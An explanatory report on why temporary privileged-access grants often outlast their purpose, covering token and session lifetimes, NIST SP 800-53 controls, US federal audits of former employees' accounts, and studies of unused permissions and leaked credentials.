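# Do temporary privileged-access grants end when they should?

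## What a temporary grant consists of and how it can fail to end

Privileged access is the power to change computer systems, their security settings or other people's access to them, beyond what ordinary use requires. For example, an administrator who decides which employees can open a payroll file has privileged access, while the employees who open it have ordinary access. Organisations often grant privileged access for a limited purpose, such as letting a contractor install a database or a technician fix a mail server. A temporary grant gives privileged access for a stated purpose or period, and should end when the purpose is fulfilled or the period expires. Standing access stays in force until someone removes it.

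The holder of a grant can be a person or a program. A backup program usually has its own account, and an AI agent, which uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision, may have one too. Security staff call the accounts and credentials of software non-human identities. Some agents are defender AIs, which hold power over computer systems to protect them from attack. In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten tenets for managing the identities of agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an agent's access under these tenets should be minimal, temporary and revocable.

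When a temporary grant ends properly, the holder's effective access returns to what it was before, which is called reversion. Anything the grant made possible that still works afterwards is residual access. Residual access matters even if the holder is honest, because anyone who steals the holder's password gets it too.

### The layers of a grant

Suppose a server fails and a company gives an engineer administrator rights from 09:00 to 13:00 to repair it. The grant has several parts, and each ends in its own way.

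The approval is at the top. A manager agrees to the request, and a ticket records the reason and the end time. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the catalogue of safeguards known as SP 800-53, requires named people or roles to approve requests to create accounts. But an approval is only a recorded decision, so closing the ticket at 13:00 changes nothing on any machine unless someone has linked the ticketing system to the systems that enforce access.

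The layer below the approval is the permission, typically an entry in a directory, which is an organisation's central database of users, groups and rights. An administrator adds the engineer to a group whose members can administer the server. The permission ends when a person or a timer deletes the entry.

The engineer then needs a credential, such as a password, key, token or certificate, to prove she has the right to act. Some credentials contain a copy of the permission, and that copy does not change when the directory does. Kerberos tickets, which Windows networks use to prove identity, work this way. Microsoft's *More Kerberos in SharePoint*, an archived blog post, gives a default life of ten hours. The ticket contains the user's group memberships, and the service that issued it cannot cancel it. If the engineer obtains one at 12:30 and stays logged in, it can list her as an administrator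 until 22:30, nine and a half hours after her grant ended. Tickets are designed this way so that servers can check them without contacting the directory each time, which makes long exchanges between machines much faster.

She uses the credential to open a session, a connection that the server has already accepted. Here too the system may work from a copy. Microsoft's documentation for Windows Server 2003 describes an access token that Windows creates when a user logs on, which lists her groups and privileges. If an administrator changes those privileges, she has to log off and on again before the token reflects the change. Oracle's *Changes to Windows Group Membership and to User Mapping* describes the same behaviour in a file-sharing service, where a change takes effect at once only if the user disconnects from every workstation. In February 2020, an administrator who signed himself Hris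 described a Linux case on a mailing list. He removed a user from the group that allowed remote login. The machine refused new logins, but the user's existing connection kept working. This is one person's observation on one configuration, though it is consistent with the vendors' descriptions of their own products.

Cloud services divide the credential and the session further. In Microsoft Entra ID, the company's cloud directory, an application receives an access token, which lasts one hour by default, and a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token without prompting the user. Entra rechecks the user's authorisation at each exchange. But most browser-based applications issue their own session token after sign-in, and Microsoft warns that Entra cannot directly revoke it. Depending on its configuration, an application might never send the user back to Entra while that token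 remains valid. So if the company disabled the engineer's whole account at 13:00, she could get no new tokens from Entra, but she might keep working in one application until nearly 14:00 and in another for as long as its own session lasted.

Official guidance differs on whether anyone can shorten that hour. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) states in a March 2025 countermeasure sheet, *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens*, that access tokens "cannot be revoked" and only expire. Microsoft says its continuous access evaluation feature lets administrators revoke them, but only for applications that support it. Administrators who have not checked which applications support the feature should plan for tokens to last the full hour.

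The last layer is whatever the engineer created or changed during the session. She may have added an account for the repaired server's backup program, given a colleague access to test the result, or copied configuration files to her laptop. These may all be legitimate parts of the repair, but none of them ends automatically when her own rights do at 13:00. How much she can leave behind depends partly on the access rules. Under what NIST calls discretionary access control, a holder may be free to pass her privileges to others or change the access rules themselves. Mandatory access control forbids both except to specially trusted holders.

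### Expiry and revocation

A grant can end by expiry, which happens at a preset time without a further decision, or by revocation, which is a deliberate act of removal. A lease is a grant that expires at the end of a fixed term unless someone renews it.

A lease differs in practice from standing access with a reminder when nobody acts. If the colleague who was meant to remove the engineer's rights goes home ill at noon, a lease still ends at 13:00, whereas with standing access the engineer is still an administrator the next morning, and quite possibly the next year. A lease can also end too early, and the engineer may lose her rights with the server half repaired. But she will notice within minutes and ask for more time, whereas rights that stay on too long inconvenience nobody. Just-in-time access applies the lease to administration generally. Privileged access is off by default, and the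 holder switches it on for a task and loses it after a short term.

Expiry does not make revocation unnecessary. If a thief takes the engineer's laptop at 10:00, the company cannot wait for 13:00.

It also matters whether a time limit applies to the permission itself or only to the credential. The database system PostgreSQL lets an administrator attach a "valid until" date to a role, its name for an account or group. PostgreSQL's manual and *CREATE ROLE(7)*, the manual page for version 16.2, both warn that this date applies only to the password, so someone who logs in by a method that uses no password can still do so after it. A short-lived credential also fails to end access if the underlying permission has no end date. The engineer's cloud token may expire every hour, but if her group membership remains, her application can fetch another one, and in effect she has standing access.

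### Four ways a grant fails to end

The most obvious failure is that nobody removes the access. The repair succeeds and the ticket closes, but the engineer's name stays in the administrators' group. Over years of repairs, she may collect rights to a dozen systems she no longer works on. This build-up of permissions that were once justified but are no longer needed is called privilege creep. If she leaves the company and her account still works, it becomes an orphaned account, one whose owner has left or cannot be identified. An auditor can find this failure by comparing current permissions with approvals, end dates and staff records, but not from the tickets alone, since they may all be closed. Usage logs then help show which permissions someone still uses.

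A grant can also be renewed until it is effectively permanent. The server fails again on Tuesday, the manager extends the rights for a week, and is still renewing them in the autumn. This is harder to catch because a snapshot of permissions on any given day shows a valid approval that ends soon. Catching it requires the grant's history: how many times it was extended, how long it has run in total compared with the original four hours, and whether a reviewer has ever refused a renewal. If software renews the grant automatically, no reviewer has had the chance to refuse.

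Sometimes an administrator orders the removal but it does not take effect everywhere, because of long-lived tickets, open sessions or systems that receive the change late. Microsoft says the service that passes account changes from Entra to other applications typically runs every 20 to 40 minutes. Some applications have no such link, so someone has to remove the user by hand, and an offline device keeps whatever data it has stored. NIST's catalogue notes that someone removed from a group may not lose access to a file or other object until she next tries to open it. The systems where the engineer used her rights provide better evidence of this failure than the directory, which will correctly show that she is no longer a member. Their logs may show activity after 13:00, and a tester can try an administrator's action both through a new login and in a session opened before the deadline. Both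 tests are needed because, in Hris's case, a new login alone would have suggested that the access had ended.

Finally, access derived from the grant may outlast it. Every test of the engineer's account confirms that her own access is gone, but the backup program's account still has the administrator rights she gave it at 11:00. She also still knows any shared password she learned during the repair, even after she is removed from the group that uses it. NIST requires organisations to have a process for changing such passwords when people leave the group. Finding derived access requires knowing what changed between 09:00 and 13:00, either from logs of new accounts, keys and permissions or by comparing the system's configuration before and after. The comparison needs a record from before the grant. So does any judgement about whether the engineer's own rights have reverted, because without a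 record of what she could do at 08:59, nobody can say with confidence which of her rights at 13:01 are left over from the grant.

### The standard in NIST SP 800-53

SP 800-53 gives a fairly precise standard for judging temporary grants. It consists of numbered controls, each of which may have enhancements that add to it. Control AC-2, on account management, requires an organisation to specify who may use a system and with what privileges, monitor the use of accounts, and review accounts at an interval it sets. The organisation must also notify account managers within a set time when an account is no longer needed, when a user leaves or transfers, or when a person's need for access changes.

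Enhancement AC-2(2) requires the organisation to automatically remove or disable temporary and emergency accounts after a period that it defines for each type. NIST explains that this should happen on schedule "rather than at the convenience of the system administrator", and that automation makes the practice more consistent. This replaces manual revocation with expiry. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, a third-party copy of the catalogue, lists the enhancement in the moderate and high baselines, the sets of controls for systems where a failure would do more than limited harm.

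The wording dates from 2020 and still stands in substance. NIST said the edits in its November 2023 release did not affect how organisations implement the controls. That release also changed the numbering, so current copies print AC-2 as AC-02, according to NIST's *SP800.53.r5.1.1 FAQ*. Release 5.2.0, issued on 27 August 2025, concerned software updates and patches, and AC-2 is not on its list of changed controls (NIST, 2025). NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a web page last updated on 24 July 2026, announces no later release.

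AC-2(2) applies to temporary accounts, but the engineer in the example has a permanent account with temporary rights added to it. AC-2(7) covers her case better, since it requires the organisation to revoke access when a privileged role is "no longer appropriate", but it sets no timer. AC-2(6), on changing privileges while a system runs, covers open sessions. NIST gives the example of revoking privileges immediately, without waiting for users to restart their sessions. AC-2(4) requires account creation and modification to be recorded automatically, which would help to trace the backup program's account. None of these enhancements limits renewals.

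NIST also lets the organisation fill in the length of the period, and has assessors judge a control against the completed statement. A common entry is 72 hours. *AC 2(2)*, a list of automated checks from the security vendor Tenable, includes that figure for temporary or emergency accounts on several operating systems. If the company had made the engineer a separate account for her four-hour repair and set it to expire after 72 hours, the account could have passed such a check and still given her 68 more hours of access than she needed for the repair.

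NIST distinguishes emergency accounts, which must expire, from "accounts of last resort", which remain available and have no automatic end date. An organisation sets up an emergency account quickly in a crisis, perhaps bypassing the normal authorisation process. An account of last resort might be a local login for use when the network is down. Many break-glass accounts, kept for emergencies in which the normal route to privileged access does not work, fit the description of accounts of last resort. Such an account is meant to last, but a particular person's ability to use it has to end after the emergency.

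## Finding accounts left open after people leave

To check whether temporary access ended on time, an auditor must first work out when the person stopped needing it. This is mostly straightforward when someone leaves an organisation, because they no longer need its accounts and personnel records usually give the date. US inspectors general, who audit federal agencies from the inside but report independently, have checked leavers' accounts many times. Most of the accounts they examined gave ordinary standing access, not temporary privileged access. The results are still relevant to temporary grants because they show how well removal works in an easy case, where the end date is known and there is little room to argue that the work is unfinished.

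### How the check works

The auditor starts with a list of everyone who left during a given period and each person's last day. The auditor then matches each person to their accounts, using an employee number or similar identifier, and finds the date each account stopped working. The auditor computes the share of accounts still active after the person's last day, and the share still active at later points, such as 7, 30 and 90 days after it. The later dates matter because the first figure counts an account that closed the next morning and one that stayed open for a year as equally late.

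Finding these accounts requires a complete list of leavers, which the personnel system may not supply. In April 2023, the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), listed 18,454 contractor employees as active in its personnel system, HRConnect. In *Former Contractor Employees Retained Access to IRS Facilities, Systems, and Equipment* (2024), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration compared them with contract records and found that 1,821, or 10 percent, no longer worked on any current contract, so a list of leavers taken from HRConnect would have missed them.

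That 10 percent is the share of records that were wrong, and far fewer people still had working access. In October 2023, 15 of the 1,821 people had active network access, and 12 of those could also reach systems with sensitive data such as tax information. TIGTA could not assess another 299 because the IRS could not find their identification numbers, so the 15 are about 1 percent of the 1,522 people whom the auditors could match. The October count leaves out any account that the IRS closed late but before the auditors looked. In February 2024 the auditors rechecked 13 of the 15, and two still had access.

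The auditor has to repeat the match for every important system. TIGTA (2025) describes 279 users who still had access to at least one sensitive system in July 2023, although the IRS's access-request system listed them as separated. The IRS had already removed all 279 from its network, so a check of network accounts alone would have missed them. The IRS says that removing them from the network reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

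Matching leavers to accounts also misses orphaned accounts whose owner nobody can identify. To find those, the auditor has to start from the accounts and look for a current owner of each. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) planned to do this for its service accounts, which programs use to run automated tasks, after an audit in 2022. HSToday reports that the audit found 653 service accounts whose passwords nobody had changed for over a year, including 338 unchanged for more than five years. An administrator who learned one of those 338 passwords and left during that time would still have known a working password.

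### Results from Homeland Security

USCIS is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose Office of Inspector General (OIG) has produced the longest run of figures that look comparable. The first report was *USCIS Should Improve Controls to Restrict Unauthorized Access to Its Systems* (2022), followed by *FEMA Should Improve Controls to Restrict Unauthorized Access to Its Systems* (2023), on the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The OIG then reported on Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) in July 2023, and Nextgov's *Cracks in ICE's access controls increase agency cyber risk, watchdog finds* gives the counts from that report. Jamison's *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP's IT Access Control* (2026) summarises the newest report, published in September 2026, on Customs and Border Protection (CBP). FEDagent's *DHS Lags on Deactivating Access for Former Employees, Contractors*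 describes a separate OIG audit of the identity cards of people who left the department.

| Agency | What the auditors checked | What counted as late | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USCIS | Statistical sample of 297 people who left in fiscal 2021 | Network access more than 24 hours after departure | 98 people (33%) | HSToday |
| FEMA | Accounts of people who had left | Active after the last workday | 75% of accounts | DHS OIG |
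| ICE | 190 people who had left | Access after the last day on the job | 159 people (84%) | Nextgov |
| CBP | Sampled employee accounts and identified contractor accounts | Not disabled promptly after departure | 20% of employee accounts, 15% of contractor accounts | Jamison |
| DHS as a whole | Cards of 137,375 people who left in fiscal 2018 to 2021 | Not revoked within 18 hours | 22% late, a further 27% perhaps never revoked | FEDagent |

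These percentages don't show that ICE was the worst of these agencies and CBP the best, because they rest on different definitions of "late". If an employee leaves at 17:00 and an administrator closes the account 16 hours later, at 09:00 the next day, the account is late by the ICE definition but meets both the 24-hour threshold at USCIS and the 18-hour limit for cards. Accounts like this one could explain some of the gap between 84 and 33 percent. For the same reason, CBP's 20 percent in 2026 is not evidence that the department has improved since 2023.

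The USCIS auditors drew a statistical sample, so their 33 percent estimates the rate among everyone who left that year, with a margin of roughly five points either way if the sample was simple and random. The card audit covered a whole population but relied on poor records. The Intercept (2022) quotes the auditors' statement that they could not determine whether officials had revoked cards promptly "or at all". The 27 percent, about 37,000 cards, therefore includes both cards that still worked and cards whose revocation nobody had recorded. DHS disputed the exact numbers but admitted that thousands of cards had stayed valid when they should not have. Pooling these results would average accounts, people and cards together, weighted by how many of each the auditors happened to examine.

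Figures from within one agency are more useful, particularly if auditors repeat the same test. FEMA's problem dates back to at least 2008, when Nextgov's *Audit shows continued weaknesses in FEMA's IT security* reported that almost 800 former employees and contractors had active accounts. But we can't tell whether the 75 percent in 2023 was better or worse, because the 2008 figure is a count without a total.

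The CBP audit also shows how an ordinary leftover account can carry privileged access. All of the agency's network users, more than 76,000 people, had access to a highly privileged service account and could change account passwords and security settings. Until CBP corrected this, anyone using a departed clerk's still-active network account could have had an administrator's power. FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities* reports that the agency has since revoked all the excessive privileges it identified.

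### Reading the ICE figures as a survival curve

Of the 159 people at ICE who kept access past their last day, 25 still had it at least 45 days later. These numbers give two points on a survival curve, which is the tool that medical researchers use to show what share of patients is still alive at each time after a diagnosis. Here S(t) is the share of leavers whose access is still open t days after they go:

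S(0) = 159 / 190 = 0.84, just after the last day

S(45) = 25 / 190 = 0.13

The typical leaver at ICE lost access within 45 days, since the curve starts above one half and is well below it by day 45, but the two points don't show when. If the agency closed the other 134 people's access the morning after they left, the average leaver had about 6 days of leftover access within the 45-day window (25 × 45 / 190). If it closed them all on day 44, the average was about 37 days. Both cases fit the published figures, though they carry very different risks.

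A common way to fill the gap is to assume that the agency closes the same fraction of open accounts each day. The number of people with access would then have to halve about every 17 days to fall from 159 to 25 in 45 days. But a constant rate is only a guess, and removals may well come in batches when someone runs a clean-up. The calculation also assumes that all 190 people had left at least 45 days before the auditors checked. If some had left more recently and still had access, the auditors could not yet know how long they would keep it, and the true S(45) might be higher. Statisticians call such cases censored and have standard methods for including them.

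At USCIS, 33 percent of leavers still had access after the 24-hour deadline, and about half of those (16 percent of all leavers, or 48 of 297) kept it for at least 22 days. If we again guess that late accounts were closed at a constant rate, the number still open halved about every 20 days, close to the ICE figure. Both agencies may take similarly long to notice an account once it misses its deadline, though four data points can't establish that. An organisation examining its own leavers can avoid this guesswork by recording the closing date of every account, which shows what share remained open on each day after departure.

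### Staff who have stopped work but not left

In 2025, many IRS employees had an ambiguous departure date because they stopped working before they officially left. Under the federal Deferred Resignation Program, they agreed to resign and went on paid leave until their separation date. That date was typically 30 September 2025, according to *IRS Financial Reporting* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The Treasury inspector general found that in June 2025 approximately 17,000 of the nearly 21,500 IRS employees on this leave still had network access, and over 14,000 could reach at least one sensitive system.

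The June figure comes to 79 percent, but it is not comparable to the 84 percent at ICE because these people were still IRS employees. In June, most of them had kept their access too long if an auditor counted from their last day of work, but none had if the auditor counted from their official separation date. The last day of work is the better starting point because the inspector general concluded that these staff had no legitimate business reason to keep the access. The NIST catalogue supports this choice, since it requires notice as soon as an account is no longer needed, not only when its user leaves. GAO separately found that the IRS had not promptly revoked network access for employees on leave.

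The same ambiguity affects a smaller result from the IRS, which lets some staff use their own phones and other devices for work. MeriTalk reports that of 52 participants in this programme who left between February and July 2025, 23 kept their access to it. Auditors raised the matter on 1 October, and the IRS removed access for all 23 the next day. Counting from their departure dates, they had kept access for at least two months after leaving. But all 23 had taken deferred resignation, and if their official separation date was the usual 30 September, the delay was two days. IRS officials provided evidence that none of them had used the agency's network after leaving. With either date, the removal itself took a day, so the rest of the delay came from nobody having noticed that it was due.

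### Why the accounts stay open

In most of these agencies, removal starts only when a manager reports the departure. ICE relied on supervisors to request that accounts be disabled. The card audit found that DHS had no adequate way to ensure managers told security officials promptly. In 2019, FEMA tried to fix the problem by requiring supervisors to schedule each removal in advance for the person's last workday, but HSToday reports that supervisors often relied on automatic backup controls instead.

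Those backup controls closed 214 of the 263 FEMA accounts that had stayed open too long. They respond to events such as a change in the leaver's pay status or the deactivation of an identity card, so they act only after another office has processed the departure. They caught forgotten accounts but could not make removal prompt. ICE's backup, a script for disabling accounts that nobody had logged into for 45 days, missed the 25 accounts at the end of the curve.

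Overlooked departures are harder to spot when an agency keeps records in separate systems. At the IRS, the procurement system recorded contract end dates, HRConnect recorded contractors' status, and a third system recorded their permissions. TIGTA found no automated check for people whom HRConnect listed as active but who had no current contract. The IRS began a clean-up in 2023, but in January 2024 auditors sampled 72 of the 1,821 misclassified people and found that HRConnect listed only 37 as separated. CBP told its auditors that it could not accurately track changes in account access over time, and its access management system did not cover all its applications.

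When an IRS contractor leaves, the employee who oversees the contract has to complete a checklist, recover the badge and computer, and ask for the person's software access to be deactivated. TIGTA reviewed 20 departures and found four checklists missing and eight incomplete, though none of the 20 contractors still had a badge or computer assigned to them. Poor paperwork makes it hard to prove that access ended, without showing that it continued.

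At the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), offboarding records differed from people's actual access in both directions. FTC OIG's *Audit of the FTC's Controls Over the Offboarding Process* (2025) reviewed 20 of the 134 employees who left in fiscal 2024. The auditors chose the 20 by judgement, so the results can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole agency. All 20 departure cases were still open, each with at least one unfinished task. In 9 of them, staff had marked the identity card as returned before it came back. They did this because a facilities group used the same software to count current employees, and open tasks for people who had left made the count wrong. The FTC has since stopped the practice.

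The actual delays in ending FTC access involved outside legal databases: the agency closed 5 of 13 Westlaw accounts and 1 of 3 PACER accounts between 8 and 59 days after the employee left. FTC OIG found no security incident resulting from any of these weaknesses. It attributed the weaknesses to software modules that did not exchange data and to the fact that no single official was responsible for making sure each departure process was completed.

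The IRS's planned remedy would automatically end a contractor's active status in the personnel system, but not necessarily their access to accounts. HRConnect now warns the responsible employee 30, 60 and 90 days before a contract ends, and the agency said the system would also mark contractors as separated 30 days after the end date, unless they were active on another contract. The employee then receives an email with a deadline for completing the remaining steps. Unless the IRS also connects the personnel record to the accounts, a contractor's access could outlast the contract if the employee ignores the email.

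### What one open account did

On 18 February 2025 Opexus, a Washington company that hosts data for federal agencies, dismissed the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter in a video call. During the call it shut off Sohaib's network access and Windows account, but not Muneeb's. Information Age's *Double trouble* reports that Muneeb logged in and issued commands for the next 56 minutes. Sims, in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired*, reports that the deletions began within six minutes. The Justice Department, describing the indictment, put the loss at about 96 databases of US government information. Sims adds that Muneeb took 1,805 files from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and federal tax information on more than 450 people.

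A federal jury convicted Sohaib in May 2026 of conspiracy to commit computer fraud and of password trafficking, along with a firearms offence. Muneeb had signed a plea deal before the trial and later tried to withdraw it. Reports differ on how long the destruction took. Inquisitr's *Man Convicted of Wiping 96 Government Databases After Being Fired*, which relays the Justice Department's announcement, puts it at several hours.

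How long an account stays open is only a partial guide to the danger. If Opexus closed the account that evening, most of the audits described above would have recorded it as closed on time. It would have met the 24-hour threshold at USCIS and passed the test at ICE and FEMA, which was whether an account was still active after the holder's last day. The 23 IRS employees in the device programme may have kept their access for months, but nobody used it to enter the network. Someone who has just been dismissed and can delete databases may do serious damage in minutes. Closing accounts during the dismissal call left Opexus no time to catch a mistake. If it had closed and tested both brothers' accounts before the call, it would have had time to notice that one still worked.

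## Measuring permissions that accumulate and go unused

Auditors can measure how long a former employee's access lasted past their last day. Current employees and most programs have no such end date. If an engineer received extra rights for a repair in March and still works for the company in October, personnel records won't indicate that those rights should have ended. Researchers and security companies therefore study privilege creep indirectly, by comparing the permissions an account holds with the ones it uses.

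### Comparing permissions granted with permissions used

The auditor first lists every permission an account holds, including those it gets through groups. The auditor then searches activity logs covering a fixed period, often 90 days, and marks each permission the account used at least once. The share used is the number of marked permissions divided by the number held. An engineer who holds 200 permissions and used 10 of them in the last 90 days has a share of 5 percent.

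Her other 190 permissions may be unused for different reasons. She may never have needed some, because an administrator added her to a group that came with 150 rights when she needed three. Some may be left over from the repair in March. She may hold others for rare events, such as restoring a database from a backup. Only the rights left over from the repair have outlasted their purpose, but all 190 lower the share equally.

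Logs that go back far enough can help separate these cases. Heavy use in March followed by silence suggests a leftover right, while use every December suggests a yearly task. A 90-day window has only about a 25 percent chance (90/365) of including a yearly task, so the permission for that task will usually look unused. A break-glass account should look unused in almost every window. Even a long log can't distinguish a right that nobody ever needed from one held for an emergency that hasn't happened yet, so the auditor also needs a record of why someone granted the right.

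The share also depends on how finely a system divides its permissions. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) counts more than 40,000 permissions across the main cloud platforms. An administrator who held all of them and used 400 different ones in a quarter, an unusually high number, would still have a share of only about 1 percent.

### Published figures

These measurements go back at least to Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which drew on risk assessments at over 150 organisations. More than 90 percent of identities, meaning the accounts of people and software, used less than 5 percent of their permissions. In its 2023 report, which covered more than 500 assessments, Microsoft put overall use at 1 percent of permissions granted and found that over 60 percent of identities had used none of theirs for 90 days. The two reports cover different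 sets of assessments and summarise use in different ways, so they don't establish Microsoft's conclusion that the gap between permissions granted and permissions used had grown. In 2023 more than half of all identities had access to every permission and resource, so the overall share used was almost bound to be low.

One figure in the 2021 report directly concerns persistence. Microsoft found that more than 85 percent of organisations had users or software identities with excessive permissions left over after a project ended. This suggests that the problem is common, but the figure counts an organisation with one such account the same as one with a thousand, and it does not show how long the accounts had been there. Microsoft used both reports to advertise its own product for managing permissions.

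Two other vendors, Oso (authorisation software) and Cyera (data-security tools), published a larger study in March 2026. Each wrote its own summary under the title *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (Oso, 2026; Cyera, 2026). They analysed 2.4 million workers with 3.6 billion permissions in business applications, and reported that workers used 4 percent of those permissions over 90 days. The definition of use is generous, because if a worker can read a set of documents and reads one, the permission to read counts as fully used. Workers touched 9 percent of the individual records they could reach.

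The headline figure of 4 percent is hard to interpret because the companies also report that only 4 in 100 workers took any action in most applications, and that these active workers used 17 percent of their permissions. If everyone held the same number of permissions, total use would be 0.7 percent (0.04 × 0.17). To reach 4 percent, the active workers would have to hold almost a quarter of all permissions. Neither summary reconciles these figures. Either way, much of the unused access seems to belong to people who never open the application. Some may have needed it for a project that has since ended, while others may have received an account because everyone in the company did.

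Cyera claims that companies can revoke unused access "without anyone noticing". That is probably true of rights that nobody needed or whose purpose has ended, but an accountant who closes the books each December would notice if the company removed her rights in October. Oso also notes that the sample consists of firms that already invest in tools to manage access, so use of permissions may be lower elsewhere.

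*Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) avoided the problem of rare events by examining what software could do instead of what it had done recently. The study covered 789 open-source serverless applications for Amazon's cloud, containing 1,293 functions. In a serverless application, a developer uploads small functions of code and the cloud provider runs them when needed. The researchers' tool finds every request to a cloud service in each function's source code, looks up the permission the request needs, and compares those permissions with the ones the developer granted. A request that runs once a year therefore counts as much as one that runs every minute.

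The developers had granted 538,390 effective permissions, of which the applications required 1,896, so 99.65 percent were unnecessary. About 98 percent of the granted permissions belonged to 184 applications whose developers had used wildcards, which grant every permission that matches a pattern. One short wildcard, for example, grants all 106 actions on Amazon's S3 storage service. These 184 applications averaged 2,878 permissions each, while the other 605 averaged fewer than 15. The medians, 9 permissions granted and 1 required, better represent an ordinary application. The tool found excess permissions in 47.7 percent of applications.

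This method cannot show persistence either, because one version of the code doesn't show what an earlier version needed. One application had 126 permissions for an image-recognition service that its code never called. Yeboah-Duako and Datta attribute cases like this to features that developers either never built or later removed. The permissions were excessive from the start if the feature was never built, but are left over if it was removed. The project's version history might show which happened, since it records deleted code. The tool also misses requests that pass through some third-party libraries, which caused one function to stop working when the researchers tested reduced permissions on real functions.

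Help Net Security's *Non-human identities push identity security into uncharted territory* reports that Veza, another seller of identity-security products, rated 70 percent of the permissions in its data as safe and compliant in 2024 and 55 percent in 2025. Most of the fall came from "ungoverned" permissions, which rose from 5 to 28 percent of the total, largely because of local accounts created outside the central identity system. People may have created many more of these accounts that year, Veza may have got better at finding them, or its mix of customers may have changed.

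### Leaked credentials that still work years later

When a developer publishes a password or key by mistake, the auditor can again measure from a known date. The owner should revoke the leaked credential promptly, even if the program using it will need a new one. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, scans public code on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and tests whether the credentials it finds still work.

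GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025) reports that about 70 percent of the working credentials found in 2022 still worked. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 64 percent still worked when the company retested the same set in January 2026. So at most about one in twelve of the remaining credentials stopped working in a year. At that rate, it would take almost eight years for half of them to stop working.

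More recent leaks suggest that owners mostly act early or not at all. In January 2026, 77 percent of the credentials leaked during 2025 still worked, compared with 70 percent of those from 2024 and 66 percent of those from 2023. The 23 percent of 2025 leaks that no longer worked had stopped within a year, and the 2025 leaks were about six months old on average if they were spread evenly over the year. For older leaks, the share still working falls by only a few points with each extra year. Owners' response may also be improving. Slightly fewer of the 2023 leaks still worked in January 2026 than of the 2022 leaks at the same age, in January 2025, though the mix of credentials may have changed.

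These figures cover only credentials that GitGuardian can test, and the company estimates that about 10 percent of the working ones carry little risk. The figures are still better evidence about removal than a usage share is, because a leaked credential should stop working no matter how often its owner uses it.

Many owners had probably received a warning, since GitGuardian automatically emails people who publish a credential and sent 2.5 million of these alerts in 2025. In a separate project with Google, it looked at leaked private keys that websites use to prove their identity. It sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations, and fewer than 10 percent responded. GitGuardian then contacted the certificate authorities, which issue the certificates for those keys and can revoke them without the holders' cooperation. All the affected certificates were revoked.

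GitGuardian also checks its customers' software credentials against its own policies, which it based on the security group OWASP's list of common risks. Of the policy breaches it flagged, 60 percent involved credentials that customers had kept past their replacement deadline. Passing that deadline doesn't by itself stop a credential from working.

### Following one organisation's permissions over time

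The studies of unused permissions mostly compare totals and don't follow individual accounts as their rights change. Parisel (2026) did follow such changes in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, recording the permissions of software identities in one Azure tenant (an organisation's own area of Microsoft's cloud) about 100 times over roughly a year. The records covered about 31,000 identities in all.

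Parisel grouped identities that held exactly the same roles at the same levels of the tenant, so that each group had a single permission profile. If identities from two profiles later came to share a profile, Parisel joined those two profiles into a lineage. At the last snapshot, 88.7 percent of lineages contained only one profile. Changes were therefore concentrated in a minority of lineages, but the permissions in the other lineages were not necessarily appropriate. A program that held needless administrator rights all year would also have a single, unchanging profile.

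Within the remaining lineages, Parisel drew an arrow from one profile to another whenever an identity moved between them, and then looked for loops. In a loop, an identity can get from any profile to any other by following the arrows. Parisel calls the loop an oscillator if every arrow has a direct reverse, and a ratchet if at least one does not. Suppose a backup program starts as a Reader, which can only view resources. It then becomes an Owner, which can change resources and give access to others, and later returns by way of Contributor, which can change resources but not give access:

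Reader → Owner → Contributor → Reader

The program went from Reader to Owner in one step but needed two to get back. This is a ratchet, although the program ends with the rights it started with.

A ratchet in this sense therefore requires access to return as well as rise. If the program had become an Owner and stayed one, there would be no loop unless another identity in the lineage made the return. Parisel might then find no ratchets to count in classic privilege creep, where permissions are added and none are removed.

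The step with no direct reverse doesn't have to increase privilege. Parisel describes ratchets as escalation, but the formal definition requires only that a direct reverse is missing. In a small lineage of about 20 identities, five shared the same ratchet, which Parisel encodes as 1/30. Each one-way step between equally privileged profiles contributes a factor of 1/2, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, depending on its place in the loop. The first three factors multiply to 1/30, and any rise or fall in privilege would have introduced a much larger prime number. Those five identities therefore went round a loop in which their privilege score never changed.

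The main result comes from the largest active lineage, which has about 1,200 identities. Parisel looked for ratchets in 21 windows of different lengths, and 132 identities had one in at least three of them. The strongest appeared in 18 windows, which Parisel takes as evidence of a lasting pattern. But all the windows ended on the same day, so each longer window contained the shorter ones. A single loop shortly before that day could appear in many of them, so the 18 appearances are not independent.

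Parisel also tested whether one short window could predict which identities would show a recurring ratchet. With windows of 18 or 21 snapshots, every flagged identity had one. With 15 snapshots, 6 of the 99 flagged identities did not. But the predictions were checked against the same year of data they came from, and Parisel acknowledges that the method would probably do worse on new data. The study did not examine whether ratchets had led to security incidents, and its results may not hold for other organisations.

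For temporary grants, the most important limitation is that Parisel did not model just-in-time access. The snapshots were also several days apart on average, so they would usually miss an engineer who gained administrator rights at 09:00 and lost them at 13:00. The study's method of rating each account by the highest privilege it regularly reaches is still useful for accounts that change over longer periods. The backup program might be a Reader on the day of an audit and an Owner two weeks later, and a thief who stole its credential could wait until it became an Owner.

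### Why people grant too much and remove too little

When a missing permission stops a user from opening a file, the user complains and waits for an administrator to fix it. Nobody asks for a surplus permission to be removed, because it causes no failure.

In *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?*, Xu, Naing and colleagues (2017) studied what administrators do when a system wrongly refuses someone access. Anecdotal evidence had prompted the study by suggesting that administrators often grant too much access to make the error go away. *Multiview* (2023), a later paper that proposes a tool for diagnosing these errors, reports that administrators introduced a security misconfiguration in 38.1 percent of the study's cases, often through trial and error.

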